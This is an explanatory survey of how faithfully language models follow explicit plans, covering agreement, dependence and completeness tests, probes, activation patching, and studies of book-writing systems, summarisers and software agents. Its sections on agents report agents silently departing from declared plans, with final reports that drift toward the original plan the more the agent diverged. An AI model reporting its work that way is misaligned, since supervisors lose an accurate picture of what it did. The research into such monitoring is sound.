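# Faithfulness of explicit plans to the text a language model generates

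## Explicit plans and three tests of faithfulness

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Some systems first produce an explicit plan, meaning an outline, a sequence of special symbols or a vector of numbers that should determine the content or structure of the text, and then write the text with the plan in place. The idea is older than neural text generation. Classic programs chose and ordered the facts before putting them into words, and *Step-by-Step* (Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan, 2019) revived that split for neural systems that describe database entries. Two facts, that John was born in London and that he works for IBM, allow twelve structures, depending on which fact comes first, which way round each one is expressed and whether they share a sentence. The plan specifies one of the twelve, and a neural network generates the wording. On a much larger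 scale, the system in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) plans a whole book and then plans each chapter before writing it.

A language model may ignore an explicit plan when it writes a text, or it may follow the plan while the most important decisions come from somewhere else. In both cases, the text can look the way a reader of the plan would expect. Three tests distinguish these situations: agreement, dependence and completeness.

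### How a prompt becomes text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens so far; the system picks one, appends it and repeats. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, write the probability of a whole text as the product $P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ is every token before position $t$. The formula has no separate term for a plan, so a plan can affect the text only by changing something that the model conditions on.

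A language model predicts the next token by passing its input through a stack of layers. Each token position starts with an embedding, a vector that represents the token there, and every layer adds to that vector. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, layer $\ell$ computes $h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ and then $h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$. The attention term brings in information from other positions, while the MLP term (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector $h_\ell$ at each position is called the hidden state. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final hidden state at the last position.

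In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state. It compares the query at the current position with the keys up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. The keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains.

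A model halfway through an essay gets more from its outline than the words alone, because keys and values are linear projections of hidden states ($k = W_K h$ and $v = W_V h$ in *InfoFlow KV* (2026)). Above the first layer, the hidden states at the outline's positions combine information from the outline's words and everything before them, including the prompt. Liu (2026) estimates in *Beyond tokens* that one sampled token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, whereas a hidden state of 4,096 or more numbers has a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits. This capacity is only an upper limit and a poor guide to how much the later text draws from a state, but it leaves ample room for information that the outline's words lack.

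### Three forms of plan

Wyatt and colleagues describe planning before writing as two sampling steps. A planner samples a plan $z$ from $P(z \mid c)$, where $c$ is the input, and a writer then samples the text $y$ from $P(y \mid z, c)$. The planner and writer may be two models or one model used at two different times. The plan comes in three forms, which differ in where they enter the writer.

A written outline enters the model's context as ordinary tokens placed before the text, so anyone can read or edit it. Software agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, often use plans this way. In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), the agent writes a multi-step plan when asked, and the plan stays in its history for the rest of the task. Moryossef and colleagues use a stricter format than prose, an ordered tree of facts for each sentence, but they also convert it to a string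 before feeding it to the network.

In *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) add a few plan tokens to a model's vocabulary and give each one a trainable embedding. They then train the model on worked solutions in which plan tokens precede every step. After training, the model generates these tokens itself. For mathematics problems, the token can name the arithmetic operation in the coming step. In other versions, it stands for a cluster of similar steps that an algorithm has found. These clusters are labeled only by number, so a person has to look at the steps that tend to follow a token to learn what it means.

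A plan embedding is a vector that the text-generating model combines with its own vectors. In *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data* (2024), a separate planner predicts an abstract "writing action" for each coming stretch of text. *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling* (2024) explains that at each sentence boundary, the system turns the predicted action $\hat{a}_i$ into a vector $c_i = W\,\mathrm{Emb}(\hat{a}_i) + b$ and adds it to the embedding of every token in the next sentence. Other designs use the plan in deeper layers. PLANNER, as Wyatt and colleagues describe it, joins a projection of the plan vector to every token's hidden state at every layer. No visible words correspond to these plans, and changing a plan means replacing its vector.

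These categories overlap. For example, the planner predicts a writing action as one item from a finite list, but the writer receives it as a vector. Models also prepare later text in their hidden states without any written plan, which is called implicit planning, and having an explicit plan does not stop them from doing this. *ParaScopes* (2025) found information about an upcoming paragraph in the hidden states at the break before it.

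### The routes from prompt to text

Suppose someone asks a model for a short essay on whether a town should close its high street to cars. Call the request X. The model first writes an outline, P, with three items:

1. trade in the shops
2. air and noise
3. access for people who cannot walk far

It then writes a three-paragraph essay, Y. In the simplest account, the request leads to the outline and the outline leads to the essay, so the request affects the essay only through the outline.

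There is also a direct arrow from X to Y, because the request is still in the context while the model writes the essay. This arrow is the $c$ in Wyatt and colleagues' second formula. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) studies the same structure in models that fill in a checklist or rubric before giving a decision. The decision can come from the checklist or directly from the input.

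The hidden states at the outline's positions can also influence the essay. These states can carry information beyond the outline's words, but the model computes all of it from the request and the outline, because sampling tokens is the only random step in generation. The same outline under two different requests produces different states, and the essay can differ accordingly. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related effect, which it calls a "dual information stream". Its models summarise a block of reasoning and then lose access to the block, but the cached states of the summary retain information that its words leave out.

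Designers can close some of the routes. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026), the module that writes the text receives a group of plan vectors and the words of the current segment, but not the question. Similarly, a second model could write the essay from the outline alone. Its hidden states would then contain nothing from the request except what the outline passes on. A request for a formal tone or a limit of 300 words would also be lost unless somebody put it into the outline. Even with the direct route closed, plan vectors can pass on a great deal of information that nobody knows how to read from them.

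### Agreement, dependence, completeness

Agreement means that the text matches the content of the plan. If $S(P)$ is the set of all texts that fit plan $P$, a text $Y$ agrees with the plan when it belongs to $S(P)$. In practice, evaluators usually score agreement by degree, for instance as the share of planned items that the text covers. The test is easy to run because it needs only a plan and a finished text.

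A model can also pass this test without using its outline. Suppose the request for the essay mentioned worried shopkeepers, exhaust fumes and a resident in a wheelchair. Almost any essay written in response would cover those three matters. Suppose someone then replaces the second item of the outline with "the cost of new paving" and runs the model again. If the new essay still has a paragraph on air and noise and none on paving, the first essay agreed with an outline that had no part in producing it. Somov and colleagues make the same point about written reasoning, where a model can produce a plausible trace and still rely on shortcuts from the input.

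This essay lacked dependence, which means that changing the plan, with all else fixed, changes the text in the way the change implies. The test keeps X, replaces P with an edited plan P\*, generates Y\*, and checks that Y\* belongs to $S(P^*)$ and that whatever the edit left alone has stayed the same. Both checks are needed because an edit can change the text in the wrong way. Suppose the edit about paving removes the paragraph on air and noise and turns the paragraph on access into one about bus fares, while paving appears nowhere. A test that checked only whether the text changed would count this as a success. Under the definition it is a failure, and it would also be one for anyone trying to steer the essay through the outline.

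Somov and colleagues avoid most disputes about what an edit implies by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule $C$ computes the right decision from the intermediate structure, such as adding up the points in a rubric. The model is consistent before the edit if its decision equals $C(M)$, where $M$ is the rubric it wrote. It counts as strongly faithful only if its new decision also equals $C(M^*)$ after the experimenters change the rubric to $M^*$. Essays have no such rule. Many texts fit one outline, and two samples from the same outline will differ even without an edit, so the experimenter has to state beforehand what the edit should change and then generate enough texts to distinguish its effect from chance variation.

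Keeping everything else fixed is also hard. *Plans Fade Fast* replays an agent's run with and without the exchange that produced the plan, and notes that the two versions differ in length, token positions and discourse structure as well as in plan content. Isolating the effect of the content would require placebos, such as filler of equal length or a shuffled plan. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) tests such placebos on mathematics problems, replacing the original plan with a plan from another problem, a version with its sentences out of order, or an empty generic plan.

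Completeness means that the decisions the plan ought to settle reach the text only through the plan's visible content. Suppose the essay now passes both earlier tests. It covers the three items in order, and when the second item is changed to paving, a paragraph on paving appears in the right place. Yet every paragraph builds towards the advice to keep the street open to cars, while the outline contains no hint of a verdict. The request had mentioned that the essay was for the owner of a nearby car park. If the request mentions the owner of a pavement café instead, and the outline stays word for word the same, the essay favours closing the street.

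Let $D(Y)$ be the essay's verdict. Completeness requires $P(D(Y) \mid P, X) = P(D(Y) \mid P, X')$ for any two requests X and X′ that could have led to the same outline. Since X and P together fix the hidden states at the outline's positions, this condition covers both the direct route and the hidden-state route. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that opposed every street closure, whoever asked, would satisfy it even though the verdict would come from the model's trained weights and appear nowhere in the outline.

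The test makes sense only once there is an agreed convention for how much a plan should settle. If everybody treats the outline as a list of topics, the essay for the car-park owner doesn't depart from it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a related point about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before an answer. They argue that words always compress what the model computes, so an omission shows that an account is incomplete but does not by itself prove that it is unfaithful. They add that a hint in the prompt can still affect the answer through the written reasoning, even if that reasoning doesn't mention the hint. The same can happen with an outline. If the car park had led the model to choose three items that all count against closure, the outline's visible content would have largely conveyed the verdict, even without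 a line that stated it.

### Source accuracy and the quality of the plan

"Faithfulness" is also commonly used to mean accuracy to a source. Moryossef and colleagues call an output faithful if it includes all the facts in the database and adds none of its own. If the essay quotes a fall in shop takings that is not in the council's report, it is unfaithful in this sense, whether or not it follows the outline. "Source accuracy" is a less confusing name for this property. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) observes that many researchers confuse fidelity to the input with whether written reasoning captures how a model reached its decision.

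The tests don't measure the quality of the plan. An outline for an essay on closing a street may be a bad one because it omits the cost, but an essay that follows it still passes the agreement test. The grading instructions in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) make the same distinction for software agents. The evaluator scores adherence from 0 to 3 on evidence of what the agent did, regardless of whether the plan was wise or the task succeeded. If the agent openly revises its plan, the evaluator scores it against the revised plan. However, a sensible outline above a sensible essay can easily convince readers that the outline guided the writing, even when it didn't. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes how convincing an explanation seems to people from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and warns that a convincing but inaccurate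 explanation may be the worst case.

### Probes and activation patching

Agreement and dependence need only texts. Tracing a route through the hidden states takes instruments that work inside the model.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to recover a piece of information from hidden states. For the essay, they would collect the hidden state at the outline's last token over many requests, label each with the finished essay's verdict, train the probe on some of the cases and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the verdict is available before the essay begins, but not that the model uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. Barez and colleagues add that low accuracy does not prove the information is absent, and that an elaborate probe may compute the property itself from unrelated features. They therefore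 advise using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations. For plans, researchers should also compare the probe with a classifier given only the outline's words. If that classifier predicts the verdict equally well, the probe has recovered no information about the verdict beyond what the outline provides.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the plan. The researcher replaces hidden states, or other internal values, in one run of the model with those from another run and watches how the output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. They save the internal values from the Louvre prompt, copy some of them into a run on the Colosseum prompt, and measure how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. This takes three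 runs, two ordinary and one patched (*PatchLens*, 2026). For the essay, the two prompts would be the car-park request and the café request, each followed by the identical outline. The researcher would copy the states at the outline's positions from the café run into the car-park run and let the model write. If the essay now favours closing the street, those states were sufficient to change the verdict, even though the outline's words were the same. If it does not, the result is harder to interpret, because the car park is still in the request and may determine the verdict directly. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that when either of two components can produce a behaviour, corrupting one of them changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it played no part.

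### Reading a plan and editing one

People already treat intermediate structures as a way to control a model's output. Somov and colleagues describe a doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist and a teacher who adjusts a score in a rubric, both expecting the final decision to change accordingly. Moryossef and colleagues suggested that users might control a text by constraining its plan or by supplying a complete one. All of these uses require the output to depend on the intermediate structure. Otherwise an edit may have no effect or an unintended one, and a high agreement score on unedited plans would not reveal the problem.

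A supervisor who reads plans instead of texts has different needs. Someone who approves thirty chapter outlines because there is no time to read the book needs agreement, since otherwise the chapters may differ from the outlines. They also need completeness for every decision that the outlines appear to settle. A council officer who approved the three neutral items about the high street could not have known from them which side the essay would take.

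## Agreement: how closely generated text matches its plan

An agreement score depends on what counts as a plan item and as evidence that the text contains it. The items in the high-street outline are easy to list, but "air and noise" could call for a full paragraph or a passing remark. Researchers handle these choices very differently, so a 70% score in one study can't be compared with a 70% score in another.

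### Ways to score a match

The scores that are easiest to compute count shared words. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (Grenander, Varia and colleagues, 2025) uses ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a generated summary shares with one written by a person. The same count could compare an essay with its outline, but it would miss the match between the outline point "air and noise" and a paragraph on exhaust fumes and the din of lorries, because the two share no key words. It would also give credit to a sentence that dismisses air and noise as irrelevant.

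Entailment scores cope better with paraphrase. They rely on a classifier that estimates whether one passage implies another. AlignScore, which Grenander and colleagues use to check summaries against their source, cuts the source into chunks of 350 tokens, finds the chunk that best supports each sentence of the summary, and averages the results. With the plan's items in place of the summary's sentences and the generated text in place of the source, the calculation becomes a measure of agreement:

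$$A(P,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\, e(y_j,p_i)$$

Here $e(y_j,p_i)$ is the estimated probability that chunk $y_j$ of the text implies item $p_i$ of the plan. In a similar method based on question answering, a program turns each item into a question, answers it once from the plan and once from the text, and compares the answers.

Both methods need plan items that make a claim. "Trade in the shops will fall" can follow from a paragraph, but "trade in the shops" is only a topic. An evaluator could rewrite the topic as "the essay discusses trade in the shops", but then a single mention might be enough to pass. The formula also measures only coverage, so an essay that covered the three topics in reverse order and added four more would still get a perfect score.

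A model given the plan, the text and a rubric can grade how well they match, taking order, emphasis and additions into account. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, for example, uses a 0–3 grade for adherence. Such grades are hard to audit, and the judging model may be lenient. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had a model decide whether the log of a coding agent's actions supported the claims in the agent's final report, then judged 99 of the claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of them and the researchers 36%. The kappa between them was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Finding evidence for a plan item in a long chapter is a similar task, so rubric scores that nobody has checked against human readers are somewhat doubtful.

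When the plan is a sequence of steps, a program can match them one by one. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied software agents whose instructions contained a standard plan for repairing a bug: navigate the code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch it, and validate the patch. A program labels each of the agent's actions with a phase and computes three numbers. Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all, order is the share whose first occurrences come in the planned order, and a third number falls when the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. An agent that writes its test before reading the code, then patches and validates, gets 1 for coverage and 3/4 for order.

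Separate scores make it possible to see what kind of departure from the plan took place, which a single grade does not. The labels were also very reliable, with a kappa of 0.99 among two annotators and the program, probably because the phases are so broad. For example, a run counts as having validated its patch regardless of the quality of the test.

Length is one of the few things in a plan that can be checked without interpretation, whereas deciding whether a paragraph is about air and noise takes judgment. *Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025) measures length error as the difference between the actual and requested word counts, divided by the requested count, so a 46-word summary is off by 8% when the request was for 50.

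### A book and its chapter plans

The longest texts with agreement scores come from *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books, each preceded by a plan derived from it, and then gave it 360 requests for new books. They rated how well each chapter followed its plan on a scale from 1 to 7 and converted the ratings to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%. Scores fell unevenly over the course of the books, from 73.1% for chapter 1 to 65.4% for chapter 2 and 50.8% for the last chapter. After chapter 1, they ranged from 37.2% to 65.5%. A score of 73.1% corresponds to an average rating of about 5.4 out of 7, not to the share of planned events that appeared in the chapter.

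The study attributes the drop after chapter 1 partly to the order of generation. The model plans the first chapter directly from the plan for the whole book and writes it at once, then plans the other chapters. This could well explain why later chapter plans fit the book plan less closely. It explains less clearly why later chapters fit their own plans less closely, since in the training format each of them also comes with its own plan and scene breakdown. The study attributes the continuing decline to the plan losing influence as the context grows. However, a general loss of quality would produce much the same decline, and very long outputs from this model do eventually collapse into repetition.

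The model still attended strongly to the components of the plan while writing later chapters, even though it could also draw on the chapters it had already written. This doesn't establish that the chapters matched the plan, because a model can attend to a plan without carrying it out.

The plan for the whole book matched the first chapter much less well, at 39.2% for original fiction and 31.1% for fan fiction. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because one chapter can't contain the plot of a book. But the book plan also differed from the short preview that the model writes first. For original fiction, the preview matched the request at 93.7%, while the book plan matched the preview at only 54.2%. An editor who approves the preview can expect a much looser match with the prose than one who approves the chapter plans.

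*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) ranks seven long-form writing systems by their outlines and again by their finished texts. The two rankings correlate only moderately, so systems with better outlines don't always produce better texts. When a strong outline leads to a weak text, the system may have abandoned the outline or followed it in dull prose. Finding out which requires comparing each text with its own outline, as the book study does.

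### Summaries that follow inaccurate plans

A text that follows its plan closely can repeat the plan's mistakes. Grenander and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, to plan before summarising short stories and television transcripts. Each plan listed the main events in short sentences, gave questions and answers about names, dates and places, or did both. For training, the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the lists of events from human-written summaries. Planning was meant to prevent invented details by tying the summaries to the source.

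Two of the researchers checked the summaries of five stories by hand. Summaries written with a plan were often well grounded in it, but they were no more accurate than summaries written without one, and the plans contained invented facts about as often as the summaries did. When the researchers replaced the small model's plans with Sonnet's, coverage of the main events improved by 10% and source accuracy by 6%.

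Five stories is a small sample, but with plans like these, agreement can conflict with source accuracy. A summary that corrected an invented event in its plan would score lower on agreement and higher on source accuracy.

### Agents that declare a plan and then act

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* uses a much stricter criterion. The researchers gave three language models tasks from four collections: household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified). In the main condition, the model writes a plan and then chooses one action at a time with the plan in its context, but it isn't forced to follow the plan.

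A rule-based program discards the parts of the plan that describe no action and matches the remaining steps with the agent's actions. A run passes only if every step appears in the planned order. It can still pass if the agent takes extra actions between steps or if some actions fail. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, averaged over three random seeds, first for all plans and then by number of plan steps.

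| Tasks | Model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
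| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

The overall results range from 12.1% to 67.9%. The paper's abstract gives a narrower range of 22–45%, which covers three of the collections and leaves out the lowest figure. Some cells for very short and very long plans are based on few runs.

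Longer plans would fail this criterion more often even if agents handled every step equally well. If an agent keeps each step with probability $q$, independently of the others, it keeps all $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. With $q = 0.8$, it would keep every step in about 51% of three-step plans ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$) and about 11% of ten-step plans ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$).

Solving the same formula for $q$, with the midpoint of each range as the plan length, gives a rough estimate of how much of the decline would occur even if the per-step rate stayed constant. For DeepSeek-V4 on Mind2Web, the 39.2% for plans of 4–5 steps implies $q = 0.392^{1/4.5} \approx 0.81$, and the two longer groups imply 0.84 and 0.77. A constant rate of about 0.8 roughly accounts for all three results. For Qwen3.6 on ALFWorld, however, the implied rate falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and then to 0.61, so the agent seems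 to have kept a smaller share of the steps when the plan was longer, although the last figure is based on very few successes.

Longer plans also tend to be of a different kind, so length itself may not be the cause. On ALFWorld, Gemma 4 preserved 49.4% of its sequential plans, which averaged 4.3 steps. It preserved 0.8% of its hierarchical plans, which divide a task into subgoals and averaged 10 steps.

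The percentages also depend on the matching rules. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs, and the kappa between them was only 0.35. The program's agreement with each of them was about the same (0.31 and 0.34). In one run, the plan was to take one pillow to the sofa and then fetch the second, but the agent tried to pick up both before delivering the first. One reader might consider the early attempt a harmless extra step, while another might think it broke the planned order. People would probably disagree more about whether a chapter has followed its outline.

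The researchers also built programs that enforce a plan's structure, for example by giving the model one step at a time. Task success often rose sharply. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48.0% of the tasks with the plan only in its context and 91.8% with the best enforced structure. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 36.0% to 44.2%.

The 91.8% comes from a method called Search, which executes three or four alternative plans and picks the most promising result, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In a control, the same model made three attempts without a plan, and with the same procedure used to pick one, it completed 52.6%. The hierarchical structure, which runs no competing plans, reached 84.0%. Extra attempts therefore explain only a small part of the improvement.

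Even so, these gains are weak evidence that agents should follow a written plan exactly. One of the enforced structures required the agent to follow a fixed list of steps without revisions. With it, DeepSeek-V4 improved modestly on ALFWorld, to 55.6%, and negligibly on SWE-bench Verified, to 37.2%. On WebArena, the model scored lower with the fixed list (37.2%) than with the unenforced plan (47.2%). Its large gains came from structures that also split up the task or tried alternatives.

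Enforcing a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes it, either. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 with the fixed list completed an average of 87% of the planned steps but finished the whole plan in only 58.7% of the tasks. On Mind2Web, it completed an average of 56% of the steps and finished the whole plan in 9.2% of the tasks. The same runs can therefore look faithful or unfaithful if an evaluator reports only one of these measures.

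### Agreement without any use of the plan

One of the household plans is to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, and put the mug in it. An agent without this plan would still have to do nearly the same things in the same order, because it can't clean a mug before it has one. The task alone therefore produces the agreement between plan and actions. The high-street essay has a milder form of the same problem, because the request already suggested all three topics.

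When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the agents' instructions, Devstral-small, a coding model, still went through the four standard phases in most runs. Its high coverage of the phases when the plan was present is therefore poor evidence that the plan had any influence. Two DeepSeek models, by contrast, mostly just navigated and patched without the plan, so the plan did visibly change their behavior.

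Coarse categories add accidental matches. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sort planned steps and executed actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then find the longest sequence of types that occurs in the same order in both, and define divergence as the share of the plan outside that sequence. The median plan had six steps and the median session 59 actions. If every action were a random draw from the six types, a session of that length would contain a given six-step sequence in the right order with probability

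$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(59,\tfrac{1}{6})\ge 6]\approx 0.94$$

Real sessions are not random, and the average divergence was 0.357 rather than close to zero. But a raw match rate means little without knowing how high it would be by chance.

A good baseline for written text uses other plans for the same request. The evaluator samples several plans $P_1,\dots,P_k$, has the model write a text from each, and scores every text against its own plan and against the others. The quantity of interest is the difference:

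$$\Delta_i = A(P_i,Y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}A(P_j,Y_i)$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the essays cover 80% of the items in their own outlines. If they also cover 74% of the items in other essays' outlines, only 6 percentage points are specific to the plan each essay came from. If they cover 30% of the items in the others, the difference is 50 points, although the raw score is still 80%.

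If the plan had no influence on the text, the two would be independent for any given request, and the difference would average zero. A clearly positive average is therefore evidence that the plan influenced the text, though it doesn't show which items in the plan did so. The average also covers only plans that the model tends to write by itself, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a person edits one. An average near zero is harder to interpret, because the plans may have had no influence, or they may have been so alike that a text written from one fits them all. Scoring the plans against each other helps to distinguish these cases.

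Comparing the text with plans for a different request would be too easy a test, because any essay on closing a street fits an outline about streets better than one about school meals, whether or not the writer looked at either.

A text written without a plan is another useful baseline. One training method that Grenander and colleagues tried would supply it. The model learns to write plans and summaries as separate tasks, so it writes the summary without a plan in its context, and any overlap between the plan and the summary comes from the story or from training.

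An invented event that appears in both a plan and a summary is better evidence that the plan influenced the summary than an event that happens in the story, because the model could have taken a real event from the story both times. However, a model may also misread the same passage twice.

### Departures from the plan

Whether a departure is a fault depends on what the plan is for. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in the 1980s that people use plans as resources for action rather than being controlled by them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined this idea in records of real work with coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. How far an agent diverged from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed its code (the odds ratio was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.35). This is a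 rough measure of quality, since developers may leave poor code alone, but the result gives no reason to treat every departure as harmful.

Some departures from the plan look sensible. When Liu and colleagues changed the standard plan to put the reproduction test after the patch, Devstral-small still wrote the test first, which helps to confirm the bug before changing any code. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Other departures look like drift, because repeating the plan every five steps made DeepSeek-V3 follow it more closely. All four models solved more problems with these reminders.

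An agreement score should count every departure from the plan, including sensible ones. If evaluators excuse the good ones, the score depends on their opinion of the plan. It is then no use to a supervisor who reads only the outlines, for whom even an improvement is a problem if nobody mentions it.

Openly declared replanning is different, because a supervisor can see which plan now applies. The rubric in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* scores the agent against the revised plan. This seems fair, but an agent that keeps rewriting the rest of its plan can hardly fail to follow it. In one of the study's enforced structures, the program can revise the remaining steps after each step. With this structure, all three models completed 100% of their planned steps on ALFWorld but succeeded at only 55% to 66% of the tasks.

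Evaluators can limit the problem by reporting agreement with both the original and the revised plan, along with the number of revisions. They should also accept a revision only if the agent declared it before taking the actions it covers. Otherwise an agent could take any actions and then write a plan to match them.

An agent's final report is an unreliable guide to undeclared departures from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured whether the sequence of actions in each report was closer to the original plan or to the log. When agents had followed their plans, the reports tended to be closer to the log. The further the agents had diverged, the more the reports resembled the plan (rank correlation 0.55). A supervisor who relies on these reports is therefore most likely to be misled when the agent departed furthest from its plan.

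## Dependence: whether editing the plan changes the text as predicted

A plan and a text can agree just because both follow the same prompt, so a test of dependence has to change the plan. In an edit test, the experimenter edits the plan, keeps the prompt the same, has the model write again, and compares the new text with what the edit implies.

When the edit changes "air and noise" to "the cost of new paving", the new high-street essay can turn out in four ways:

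- The predicted change: a paragraph on paving takes the place of the one on air and noise, and the rest of the essay stays much the same.
- No change: the essay covers air and noise as before and never mentions paving.
- An unrelated change: the essay is different, but not in the way the edit implies, as in the earlier case of the bus fares.
- A silent return to the original plan: the second paragraph opens with a sentence on paving and then discusses exhaust fumes, with no notice of the switch.

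The model can return to the original plan's items even when that plan is no longer in its context, because the request that suggested them is still there. This failure is probably the hardest to detect, since a program that searches the essay for the word "paving" will still find it. An essay that openly says paving has little to do with the question and then moves on also departs from the edited plan, but the reader can see that it does.

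### Tasks with one required answer

Judging these outcomes is much easier when a rule fixes the right answer. Suppose a rubric for student essays gives 3 points for a clear claim, 2 for evidence and 1 for a counter-argument. A model marks the claim and the counter-argument as present and the evidence as missing, so the grade should be $3+0+1=4$. The experimenter then changes the evidence mark to present, and the correct grade becomes $3+2+1=6$. If the model still gives a 4, the edit had no effect, and if it gives a 5, the edit changed the grade but not to the one the rubric requires.

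Somov and colleagues ran this kind of test on four tasks.

| Task | What the model writes first | Edit | What has to change | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A true/false rubric for a student's chemistry answer | Switch entries | The grade | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Yes/no answers to questions about a claim | Switch answers | The verdict on the claim | 178 |
| TabFact | A query that checks a statement against a table | Change a column or operator | Whether the table supports the statement | 1,252 |
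| CRUXEval | The value of each variable as a short program runs | Change one value | The program's output | 788 |

The model first writes the structure and its decision. The experimenters then add an error to the structure if it is correct, or replace it with the correct one if it is wrong. They remove the original from the context and put the new structure in its place at the start of the model's answer, followed by words such as "Final grade", so the model writes only the decision.

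The twelve models came from the Qwen 3, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. They are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The experimenters turned off random sampling, so chance can't explain a changed decision.

They computed two main scores. In case $i$, let $\hat m_i$ be the structure the model wrote and $\hat y_i$ its decision, let $m_i^*$ and $\hat y_i^*$ be the structure and decision after the edit, and let $C$ be the rule that turns a structure into the required decision. Set $a_i=1$ if the first decision fits the first structure, $\hat y_i=C(\hat m_i)$, and $a_i=0$ if it does not. Likewise, set $b_i=1$ if the decision after the edit fits the edited structure, $\hat y_i^*=C(m_i^*)$, and $b_i=0$ if it does not. Over $N$ cases, the scores are

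$$F_{\mathrm{ID}}=\frac{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_N}{N}$$

$$F_{\mathrm{Strong}}=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_Nb_N}{N}$$

$F_{\mathrm{ID}}$ ("ID" stands for "in-distribution") measures agreement before the edit. $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ counts only the cases that pass both before and after the edit, so it can never be higher than $F_{\mathrm{ID}}$. The difference is the share of cases in which the model was consistent with its own structure but failed to follow the edited one.

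RiceChem's instructions are simpler than the weighted rubric above because every true item counts for one point. One student explained why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight rubric items as true and gave the answer a 7. When the experimenters switched one item to false, the model gave a 6, as the instructions required.

In another case, the same model marked four rubric items as true but gave a grade of 6. (The paper describes this rubric as supporting a 6, but the list it prints has four true items.) With the correct rubric, which had two true items, the model gave a 2. It followed the correction, but the formula would not count this case towards $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ because the first grade didn't match the first rubric.

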